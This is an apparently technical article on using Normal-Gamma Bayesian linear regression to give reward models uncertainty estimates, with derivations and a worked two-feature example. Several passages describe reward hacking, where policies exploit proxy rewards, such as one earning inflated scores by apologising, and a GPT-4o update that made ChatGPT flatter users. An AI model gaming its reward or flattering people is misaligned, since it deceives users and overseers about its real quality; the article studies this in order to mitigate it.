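# Normal-Gamma Bayesian linear regression as an uncertainty layer for reward models, and where its assumptions fail under distribution shift

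## Reward models, over-optimisation and the need for an uncertainty estimate

Normal-Gamma Bayesian linear regression is a method from classical statistics that fits a linear formula to noisy data and gives an exact expression for the uncertainty of each prediction. It suits reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, because the last step of a reward model is also a linear formula.

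A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores in place of human ratings because a training run needs scores for far more answers than people could read. But a language model trained to raise its score can keep doing so after its answers stop improving, and even while they get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A reliable uncertainty estimate for each score might let developers anticipate the problem or steer training away from it.

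### Learning a score from comparisons

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt x, and an annotator prefers one of them, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. To get from such choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In it the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

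P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half, a difference of 1 into 73 per cent and a difference of 3 into 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the network scores both answers in a pair equally, the pair adds 0.69 to the sum. The pair adds 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

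The network itself has two parts, which Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the common design. The large part is a feature extractor, a pretrained language model that reads the prompt and answer and produces a feature vector φ(x, y), typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The small part is a linear head, a vector w with one weight per feature. The reward is their product:

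r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y)

Ono and colleagues add a constant b, but it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the comparisons cannot determine its value. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way, so a reward has no natural zero. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) omit b and read the features at the final token of the answer.

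With a linear head, the reward difference inside the loss becomes wᵀ(φ⁺ − φ⁻). Each comparison therefore constrains w only along the direction in which the two answers' features differ. The data do not constrain w along directions in which the training answers never differed, so its trained value there depends more on its initial value than on anyone's preferences.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

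The simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws n answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger n means a more extensive search.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy. To keep it from wandering too far from where it started, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

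E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the reference policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under π₀. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

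The optimal policy π(y|x) under this objective is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), a result that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores one answer half a point too high, the exponential raises the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one by a factor of exp(5), or about 150.

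### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of the answers, but human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point of a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. Its score is the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores are the proxy rewards. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores.

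The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, levelled off, and fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(A − B·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(A − B·log d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method, and they depend on the size of the reward model and its data set. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1) and falls more gradually, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The researchers chose the parabola using runs with n up to 1,000, then extended the search to 60,000 samples and found that the curve still fit.

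Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but did not raise the curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

These results are from 2022, with models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold reward was itself another model's output. But the pattern has held when nearly every part of the set-up was changed. Ono and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models on a summarisation task and saw the gold reward peak at a divergence of around 100 nats and then collapse, while the proxy kept rising. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the gold model with the correct answers to school mathematics problems. As the reward model was used to select from more samples,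 accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent by 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

Replacing the scalar reward model with a language model that grades answers in words does not help much either. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a language model as a judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. The score from a stronger judge, not used in training, peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower afterwards, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. In Ye and Benton (2026), *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, the decline began within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied considerably between runs.

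This fall in true reward is common but not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward in best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Whether it falls depends more on the kind of error in the proxy than on the size of the error. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It scores every answer wrongly but does no harm, because it ranks them correctly. Retraining the reward model can also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) retrained it over several rounds and found that over-optimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next.

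The clearest real-world parallel to these results is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the company began to withdraw it after three days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. The incident involved a worse proxy rather than too much optimisation of a fixed one, so it supports the general concern but not the specific curves.

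### Why optimisation shifts the distribution

A reward model learns from answers sampled from a language model in the ordinary way, but optimisation favours answers that are rare in such samples. In best-of-n with 512 samples, the probability that the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers by proxy reward is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², which is over 99 per cent. Accuracy on typical held-out pairs is therefore poor evidence of accuracy on the selected answers. Selection causes this shift even when the prompts and users stay the same.

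If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, selecting the highest-scoring answers also tends to select those with positive errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

This alone does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues showed that if the gold reward is normally distributed and the error is independent normal noise, the expected gold reward rises with the proxy reward at a slope of Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)). With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of expected gold reward, so the gold reward should never fall. Since it did fall in their experiments, they concluded that the noise must have some other form or that another mechanism was at work, and they attributed the fall mainly to the proxy's failure outside its training distribution.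 For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then favour answers so long that this is no longer true.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the reference policy than best-of-n can, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The trained policy can then routinely produce answers that the reference policy would almost never have written. Ono and colleagues measured the proxy's accuracy in comparing the policy's current answers and found that it fell towards 50 per cent, or chance, as the divergence grew. The proxy still gave every answer a score, with no indication of how reliable that score was.

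### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues state that scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss provide no uncertainty. These models do output a probability for each comparison, but the same probability can arise for different reasons. A predicted preference of 55 per cent could mean that people are split almost evenly over two familiar answers, or that the training data contained nothing like either answer and the model's weights happen to give them similar scores. Statisticians call the uncertainty in the first case aleatoric and in the second epistemic, and the two call for different responses.

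Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the labels. More comparisons would help a reward model learn the underlying rewards, but each new label would be just as noisy. In a simulation by Aouad and colleagues, drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always preferring the answer with the higher gold reward changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, so more data would reduce it. Suppose that all the comparisons concern English prose and the policy begins to answer in computer code. The features that respond to code hardly varied in training, so very different weights on them fit the comparisons equally well but give the code very different scores. A few hundred labelled pairs of code answers would remove most of this uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty in reward models, and focuses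 on this kind because any preference data set is a small sample of natural language. Epistemic uncertainty is also the more relevant kind for over-optimisation, because a policy optimised for high scores moves towards answers unlike those in the labelled data.

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Across the comparisons where a calibrated reward model gives one answer a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, people choose that answer about 70 per cent of the time. If the model puts an interval around each score, its 90 per cent intervals should contain the true value about 90 per cent of the time.

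Developers have other defences, but each has a drawback. They can check the policy against a better judge during training, but the one in Yang and colleagues' experiments cost twenty times as much per token as the training judge, and Ye and Benton, in their experiments with prompted graders, used most of their budget of expert judgements to detect over-optimisation and choose between proxies. They can collect more comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gold reward grows in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40 per cent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. Or they can tighten the KL penalty, but this holds the policy back from good unfamiliar answers as well as bad ones.

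A Bayesian linear head keeps the feature extractor fixed, replaces the single weight vector w with a probability distribution over weight vectors, and uses that distribution to compute a variance for every score. The variance is large when an answer's features point in a direction that the training data barely covered, and computing it requires no second reward model or new labels. Whether this is enough depends on how reward models fail. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned during its own training to score apologies highly. The policy then earned inflated rewards by apologising, until the training run collapsed. Apologies may not look unfamiliar to a reward model that learned to overrate them from its data, so a variance formula based only on the training features may not reveal that their scores are unreliable.

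## Computing the posterior and the predictive distribution

Bayesian regression starts from a prior, a distribution that describes the weights before any data, and updates it with the labels to get a posterior. For most models the posterior has no formula, so software has to approximate it. But for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Normal-Gamma prior, the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, a property called conjugacy, so fitting the model only requires updating four quantities.

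Researchers applied the method to neural networks well before they used it for reward models. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested it on tasks in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. They trained a network as usual, ignored its output weights and fitted the regression to the features from its last hidden layer. No method performed best on every task, but they judged this one robust and easy to tune. Several methods that modelled uncertainty across the whole network did poorly.

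### The model and the prior

Each training row pairs a feature vector φ with a numerical label y, such as a rating. (Preferences have to be turned into numbers first, or they call for an approximation like the Laplace approximation in *RewardUQ*.) The model is

y = wᵀφ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 1/τ)

The noise ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/τ, where τ is the noise precision. Every row has the same τ, and the noise in one row is independent of the noise in the others. Both w and τ are unknown, so the prior covers both:

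w given τ ~ N(m₀, (τΛ₀)⁻¹)

τ ~ Gamma(a₀, b₀)

The vector m₀ is the initial guess at the weights, and the matrix Λ₀ sets how strongly the prior pulls them toward that guess. A common choice is m₀ = 0 and Λ₀ = λI, where I is the identity matrix. The Gamma density is proportional to τ^(a₀−1) · exp(−b₀τ) and has mean a₀/b₀. It is equivalent to 2a₀ earlier observations whose squared errors total 2b₀. Because τ also appears in the distribution of w, the prior covariance of the weights scales with the noise variance 1/τ, which makes the posterior Normal-Gamma as well.

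Textbooks differ over whether to put the prior on the precision or the variance, which Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, considers very confusing for students. The variance version is called the normal-inverse-gamma. It gives the variance 1/τ an inverse-gamma distribution with the same a₀ and b₀, and every result below is identical. Mistakes are more likely to come from software, since some Gamma functions expect b₀ and others expect 1/b₀. There is also a misprint in Riquelme and colleagues' formula for the updated b, which uses a prior covariance instead of the prior precision. This doesn't affect their results because their prior mean is zero.

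### Completing the square

Let Φ be the matrix whose n rows are the training feature vectors, d the number of features, and y from here on the vector of n labels. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood of the labels times the prior:

p(w, τ | y) ∝ τ^(n/2) exp(−½τ‖y − Φw‖²) · τ^(d/2) exp(−½τ(w − m₀)ᵀΛ₀(w − m₀)) · τ^(a₀−1) exp(−b₀τ)

The weights appear only in the two quadratic terms, ‖y − Φw‖² and (w − m₀)ᵀΛ₀(w − m₀). Multiplied out, their sum is

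Q = wᵀ(Λ₀ + ΦᵀΦ)w − 2wᵀ(Λ₀m₀ + Φᵀy) + yᵀy + m₀ᵀΛ₀m₀

Completing the square means rewriting Q as a single square, (w − mₙ)ᵀΛₙ(w − mₙ), plus a remainder that does not contain w. The square expands to wᵀΛₙw − 2wᵀΛₙmₙ + mₙᵀΛₙmₙ. Matching the first two terms with those in Q gives

Λₙ = Λ₀ + ΦᵀΦ

mₙ = Λₙ⁻¹(Λ₀m₀ + Φᵀy)

The remainder is yᵀy + m₀ᵀΛ₀m₀ − mₙᵀΛₙmₙ. Half of it joins b₀ in the exponent, and the factor τ^(n/2) joins τ^(a₀−1), so

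aₙ = a₀ + n/2

bₙ = b₀ + ½(yᵀy + m₀ᵀΛ₀m₀ − mₙᵀΛₙmₙ)

What is left is again a Normal-Gamma distribution, with w given τ ~ N(mₙ, (τΛₙ)⁻¹) and τ ~ Gamma(aₙ, bₙ).

The matrix Λₙ measures how much evidence the data provide about each direction in feature space, and it does not depend on the labels. The vector mₙ is a weighted average of the prior mean m₀ and the ordinary least-squares estimate, with more weight on the latter in directions the data cover well. When m₀ = 0 and Λ₀ = λI, mₙ equals the estimate from ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

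The formula for bₙ is easier to interpret in another form, which Christen (2024), in *Bayesian Linear Models*, derives and prefers:

bₙ = b₀ + ½[‖y − Φmₙ‖² + (mₙ − m₀)ᵀΛ₀(mₙ − m₀)]

The first term in the brackets is the sum of squared residuals, and the second penalizes the distance between the posterior and prior means. Neither term can be negative, so this form is also more numerically stable than the first form, which subtracts one large number from another.

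The features of a reward model are often nearly redundant, and the training answers may not vary at all in some directions. Least squares then has no unique solution, but the prior keeps Λₙ invertible as long as Λ₀ is. In a direction with no data, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the uncertainty there depends on the λ the developer chose and the overall noise level.

### From the posterior to a prediction

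For a new answer with features φ, let

h = φᵀΛₙ⁻¹φ

If τ were known, the reward wᵀφ would have a Gaussian posterior with mean mₙᵀφ and variance h/τ, where h is the leverage. A new label y* also includes independent noise with variance 1/τ, so its total variance would be (1 + h)/τ.

Since τ is unknown, the last step is to average over its posterior. Multiplying the Gaussian density of y* by the Gamma density of τ and integrating over τ gives

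p(y* | y) ∝ [bₙ + (y* − mₙᵀφ)² / (2(1 + h))]^−(aₙ + ½)

This is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. It has 2aₙ degrees of freedom, is centred on mₙᵀφ, and has the squared scale

(bₙ/aₙ)(1 + h) = bₙ/aₙ + (bₙ/aₙ)h

The first term of the sum is the aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, which is the same for every answer. The second is the epistemic uncertainty.

A developer who wants to estimate an answer's quality, rather than the next annotator's rating of it, needs only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The reward wᵀφ has a Student-t distribution with the same centre and degrees of freedom as the predictive distribution, but its scale is √((bₙ/aₙ)h), called the epistemic scale. The reward's standard deviation is larger than this scale by a factor of √(aₙ/(aₙ − 1)), or about 1 per cent larger when aₙ is 52.

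The same formula applies to the difference between two rewards, with φ₁ − φ₂ in place of φ. The difference matters because training and selection depend on it, and because the errors in the estimated rewards of two similar answers largely cancel.

These calculations take little time or memory. With 4,096 features and 60,000 rows, computing ΦᵀΦ takes about a trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor finishes in seconds, and Λₙ takes up 134 megabytes. Christen recommends a Cholesky decomposition, which writes Λₙ as LLᵀ with L lower triangular. The leverage is then the squared length of the vector u that solves Lu = φ. Computing it takes about 8 million multiplications for each new answer, a tiny fraction of what the reward model needs to compute φ.

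### A two-feature example

Suppose a reward model has two features, one that responds to prose and one that responds to code. The training data contain 99 prose answers with φ = (1, 0), whose labels sum to 99, and 3 code answers with φ = (0, 1), whose labels sum to 4. The squared deviations of the labels from their group averages total 23.18. The prior is m₀ = 0, Λ₀ = I, a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 0.25.

Each row adds 1 to one diagonal entry of Λ₀, so Λₙ = diag(100, 4). The vector Φᵀy is (99, 4), and dividing it by the diagonal of Λₙ gives mₙ = (0.99, 1.00). The prior barely moves the prose weight from its group average of 1, but it pulls the code weight down from 1.33 because only three labels support the code weight.

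For the noise, aₙ = 1 + 102/2 = 52. The sum of squared labels is 23.18 + 99 + 5.33 = 127.51, and mₙᵀΛₙmₙ = 98.01 + 4 = 102.01. Half the difference is 12.75, so bₙ ≈ 13 and bₙ/aₙ ≈ 0.25, which corresponds to a noise standard deviation of about half a point.

| Features φ | Predicted reward | Leverage | Epistemic scale | Scale for a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
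| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| (1, 3) | 3.99 | 2.26 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The answer at (1, 3) has a code feature three times as large as any in training. It gets by far the highest score, and its epistemic scale is 15 times that of ordinary prose. With 104 degrees of freedom, the central 95 per cent interval for its reward is 2.50 to 5.48, compared with 0.89 to 1.09 for ordinary prose. An optimiser that uses only the scores will choose (1, 3).

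A nearby answer at (1, 2.9) has an epistemic scale of 0.73. The difference between the previous answer and this one is (0, 0.1), which has a leverage of 0.0025 and an epistemic scale of 0.025. The predicted difference in reward is 0.1, four times that scale. Each answer's reward is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly certain which answer is better, because any error in the code weight affects both rewards almost equally.

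In the last row of the table, the epistemic scale is exactly zero at (0, 0), although no training row lies there. With φ = 0 the predicted reward is zero whatever the weights are, so uncertainty about the weights has no effect. Leverage depends on the length and direction of φ, measured from the origin. Doubling φ quadruples the leverage and halving φ cuts it to a quarter, even if no training answer looks like the result. *Super Apriel* (2026), which uses these formulas to choose between configurations of a language model, describes the variance as growing with distance from the training data, a common misunderstanding. Adding a constant feature of 1 to every row removes the exact zero, but the leverage is still not a distance.

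A new answer's leverage can be compared with the leverages of the training rows, which are each below 1 and add up to at most d. In the example they total 1.74. With 4,096 features and 60,000 rows, their average is at most 0.07. A new answer with a leverage above 1 has a higher leverage than any answer in the training set, and more epistemic variance than noise variance.

### Adding one row at a time

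The posterior after one batch of labels can serve as the prior for the next. Developers can therefore add new labels without returning to the old data, and the order in which the labels arrive makes no difference. For a single new row, now with y as its one label, the update needs only the current inverse S = Λ⁻¹, the leverage h = φᵀSφ, and the prediction error e = y − mᵀφ:

S ← S − (Sφ)(Sφ)ᵀ / (1 + h)

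m ← m + Sφ · e / (1 + h)

a ← a + ½

b ← b + e² / (2(1 + h))

Every S and h on the right is the value before the update. The first line is the Sherman-Morrison identity, which *BaRe-Mem* (2026) proves by multiplying the two matrices and checking that their product is the identity. The second line changes the weights in proportion to the error, so a label that the model predicted perfectly leaves them unchanged, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes for ordinary least squares. Even such a label reduces the answer's leverage from h to h/(1 + h).

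Suppose a developer pays for one label at (1, 3), and the label is 2.36, which is 1.63 below the predicted reward of 3.99. The weights move to (0.985, 0.625), and the predicted reward drops to 2.86. The leverage falls from 2.26 to 0.69, and the epistemic scale falls from 0.75 to 0.42. This one label on an unfamiliar answer changes the model far more than a hundredth label on a prose answer would.

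Each one-row update takes O(d²) operations, however many rows came before. *Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* (Liu, Song and Djurić, 2026) uses this kind of recursion in a model run on a stream of 6.86 million flight records. For larger batches, it is simpler to keep running totals of ΦᵀΦ, Φᵀy, yᵀy and n, which are enough to rebuild the posterior. One-row updates match the batch result only in exact arithmetic, and rounding errors accumulate, so it is wise to rebuild the posterior occasionally even when updating one row at a time.

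The totals are valid only for the feature extractor used to compute them. If developers retrain the reward model, every φ changes and they must recompute the features of all old answers. Riquelme and colleagues did this each time they updated their network, but warned that it may require too much computation in practice.

### The marginal likelihood

The model also assigns a probability density to the whole set of labels, averaged over all the weights and noise levels that the prior allows. This is the marginal likelihood, or model evidence. Its logarithm has a closed form:

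log p(y) = −(n/2) log 2π + ½ log|Λ₀| − ½ log|Λₙ| + a₀ log b₀ − aₙ log bₙ + log Γ(aₙ) − log Γ(a₀)

Here |Λ| is the determinant of Λ, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The term −aₙ log bₙ increases as the fit gets closer, while the two determinants penalise flexibility. The marginal likelihood also equals the product of the predictive densities of each label given the earlier ones, so it measures how well the model predicts labels it has not yet been fitted to, without setting any data aside.

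In the two-feature example, a developer can use the marginal likelihood to judge whether to include the code feature. Without it, the model predicts 0 for the three code answers, and bₙ rises from 13 to 15. The better fit with the feature multiplies the marginal likelihood by (15/13)⁵², or about 1,700, and the determinant term halves that factor. The marginal likelihood is therefore about 850 times higher with the code feature, although only three labels inform the comparison.

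The same formula can help choose the prior. Changing Λ₀ from I to 0.2 · I multiplies the marginal likelihood by about nine, while changing it to 0.01 · I multiplies it by only 1.4. The choice hardly affects predictions for ordinary prose, but 0.2 · I raises the predicted reward at (1, 3) from 3.99 to 4.75. Choosing the prior this way relies only on the available labels, which provide little information about answers far outside the training set.

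Maximising the marginal likelihood is a fairly safe way to tune one or two numbers, but not a whole network. When Ober and Rasmussen (2019) trained the features themselves this way in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, the model overfit most of their data sets, generally more with two hidden layers than with one.

### How labels affect the width

The labels affect the epistemic scale only through bₙ/aₙ, a single noise estimate for the entire data set. Leverage depends only on the features, so a developer can work out which answers will have the widest intervals, and by what ratio, before collecting any labels. At (1, 3) the epistemic scale is 15 times that at (1, 0), regardless of the labels. This helps in deciding which answers to label, but disagreement about one kind of answer does not widen the intervals for that kind specifically.

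Suppose all 99 prose labels are exactly 1 and the three code labels are −2.07, 1.33 and 4.74. The group sums are unchanged, and the total squared deviation is the same to rounding, so every number in the table stays the same. The model still gives an epistemic scale of 0.25 for code, although the average of three labels so far apart has a standard error of about 2. It also still gives half a point of noise for prose, although the prose labels have none.

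A surprising label can even move epistemic uncertainty in the wrong direction. If, with the original data, the new label at (1, 3) were 10 points away from the prediction, or 11 times the predictive scale, this would be strong evidence that the model predicts rewards for such answers poorly. Yet the epistemic scale there would fall from 0.75 to 0.61, because the drop in leverage outweighs the rise in estimated noise. The epistemic scale for ordinary prose would rise from 0.05 to 0.07, although nothing has cast doubt on the predictions there.

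### When the Gamma part matters

Treating the noise variance as unknown gives the predictive distribution heavier tails than a Gaussian. The effect shrinks as the degrees of freedom, 2aₙ = 2a₀ + n, increase. A central 95 per cent interval extends 2.086 times the scale parameter either side of the mean at 20 degrees of freedom, 1.983 times at the example's 104, and almost exactly the Gaussian 1.960 times at 60,000. For a reward model with tens of thousands of labels, a developer could fix the noise variance at bₙ/aₙ and use a Gaussian with no noticeable difference.

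The noise variance estimate bₙ/aₙ can be too low even with a lot of data. Fitting d weights absorbs some of the noise, and classical regression corrects for this by dividing the squared residuals by n − d. The Bayesian formula divides by n + 2a₀ and relies on the penalty term in bₙ to make up the difference. If the prior is much too loose, the penalty is close to zero and the estimate is about 1 − d/n times the true noise variance. With 4,096 features, this makes the intervals 3 or 4 per cent too narrow at 60,000 rows and 29 per cent too narrow at 8,192. Banerjee's *Bayesian Linear Model* shows that the classical n − d returns in the limit of no prior information about the weights if a₀ is set to −d/2, which is not a proper Gamma prior but gives a usable posterior when n exceeds d.

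There is some evidence that the Gamma prior helps in other ways. Ober and Rasmussen compared ten variants of small networks, each with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, on nine standard data sets. The two best variants both used a normal-inverse-gamma prior, with average ranks of 3.3 and 3.7. The next best, at 4.6, fitted the noise variance as an ordinary parameter while training the features. The gap was far wider when they held out a band of inputs from training and tested on that band. On one data set, the average log likelihood was −12,295 for the variant with fitted noise, against −2.3 and −5.8 for the two normal-inverse-gamma variants.

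But all three variants averaged over the noise level before making their final predictions, so the heavier tails probably do not explain the difference. Feature training is a more likely cause, because a network that can adjust both its features and its noise estimate tends to push that estimate towards zero. A layer fitted to a finished reward model does not change the features, so it would not gain from the Gamma prior in this way.

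## Choosing features and turning preferences into regression targets

The closed-form posterior needs a number y for every training row, but preference data record only which of two answers an annotator chose. A developer can use ratings instead of choices, take scores from another model, or keep the choices and approximate the posterior. These options rest on different assumptions about people's judgements, and the resulting uncertainty estimates measure different things.

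### Ratings

Some preference data began as ratings. In UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, a language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Developers usually convert these ratings into pairs, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, object that this discards information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

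Their own reward model, ArmoRM, learns from the ratings directly. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 network already trained with a Bradley-Terry objective, froze it, and saved its features for every rated answer. They then used ordinary least squares to fit a linear layer to ratings of 19 attributes from eight data sets, which required only a CPU. This gave them a weight vector for each attribute but no variances. Running the Normal-Gamma updates on the same saved features would give both.

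Ranking answers requires a single score, so a second small network uses the prompt to set how much each attribute counts. These proportions are constant for a given prompt, so the final reward is still linear in φ. The variance formula therefore still applies if the developer also estimates how the attributes' errors correlate, but it omits any error in the proportions themselves.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features scored 83.6. Training on ratings may not explain the whole improvement, because ArmoRM's second network was trained on ten sets of comparisons.

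Unlike learning from comparisons, regression on ratings assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that all raters use the scale the same way.

### Scores from another model

Where no ratings exist, a stronger reward model can supply the labels. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) did this in one experiment in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward while they trained a smaller one. Gao and colleagues used their gold model similarly but turned its scores into comparisons. Regressing on the scores keeps the size of each difference.

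When the targets are a stronger model's scores, the residuals contain no annotator noise, because that model gives the same answer the same score every time. The noise term then measures only how badly a linear function of φ fits the scores. The epistemic scale describes uncertainty about the stronger model's score, not about human preferences. If that model overrates apologies, the new layer will learn to overrate them too, and its epistemic scale will shrink as it gets more labels.

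Scores from a model trained on comparisons also have no natural zero, so they may contain a different offset for each prompt, which the regression would treat as noise. Developers can remove these offsets by regressing the difference between two scores for the same prompt on the difference between their feature vectors.

The prior must also match the scale of the labels, which varies between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, reports that the typical gap between the scores of two answers in a pair is 4 to 10 points for one Skywork reward model but 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If the labels are c times larger, m₀ must be c times larger and b₀ c² times larger to express the same prior. Rescaling the labels to a variance of 1 before fitting is simpler.

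### Keeping the Bradley-Terry likelihood

A developer who has only comparisons could label each pair +1 or −1 according to which answer won and run the regression on those labels. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the average label levels off as the reward difference grows, and a straight line cannot fit that curve. A reward difference of 3 gives an average label of 0.91, and a difference of 6 gives 0.995.

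The alternative is to keep the logistic likelihood and approximate the posterior. Let z = φ⁺ − φ⁻ be the feature difference for one comparison, so that wᵀz is the predicted reward difference, or margin. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and precision λ on each weight, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

J(w) = −Σ log σ(wᵀz) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum runs over all comparisons. The derivative of −log σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)), so the gradient of J is

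−Σ (1 − σ(wᵀz)) z + λw

Differentiating again, with σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H = Σ σ′(wᵀz) zzᵀ + λI

J has a single minimum ŵ, found by ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The gradient is zero there, so close to ŵ

J(w) ≈ J(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

Taking the exponential of −J turns this quadratic into a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. This is the Laplace approximation, applied only to the last layer. The reward difference between two answers then has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is now the difference between their features.

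The factor σ′ sets how much each comparison counts. It is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.20 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs of answers that differ by one unit in a feature for following instructions, and prefer the answer with more of it 98 times. They judge another 100 pairs that differ by one unit in a feature for formal tone, and split evenly. With λ = 1, the fitted weight is 2.95 for following instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and 0 for formal tone, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 98-to-2 split leaves more uncertainty because a wide range of large weights would produce nearly unanimous choices.

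For the same reason, the exact posterior for the first weight is skewed. The votes are stronger evidence against a much smaller weight than against a much larger one, but the Gaussian is symmetric and gives them equal density when they are equally far from its mean.

Mistakes in scaling λ are common because training software usually averages the loss over comparisons, while H uses the sum. With n comparisons, a penalty λ on the averaged loss corresponds to nλ in the formula for H. As printed, the formulas in *RewardUQ* use the average to fit the weights and the sum to compute H, with the same λ in both. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the fit implies a prior precision of 620, but H contains 0.01. In a direction without data, the reported width is therefore about 250 times the width implied by the fit.

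### Dropping the weights

Das and colleagues use H in their theory, but in their practical algorithm they replace it with

V = Σ zzᵀ + λI

Choosing which pairs to label next requires updating the matrix repeatedly. Every change in w changes all the weights σ′ in H, so the whole sum has to be recomputed. V leaves out these weights, so each new comparison only adds one term. *RewardUQ* drops the weights for the same reason.

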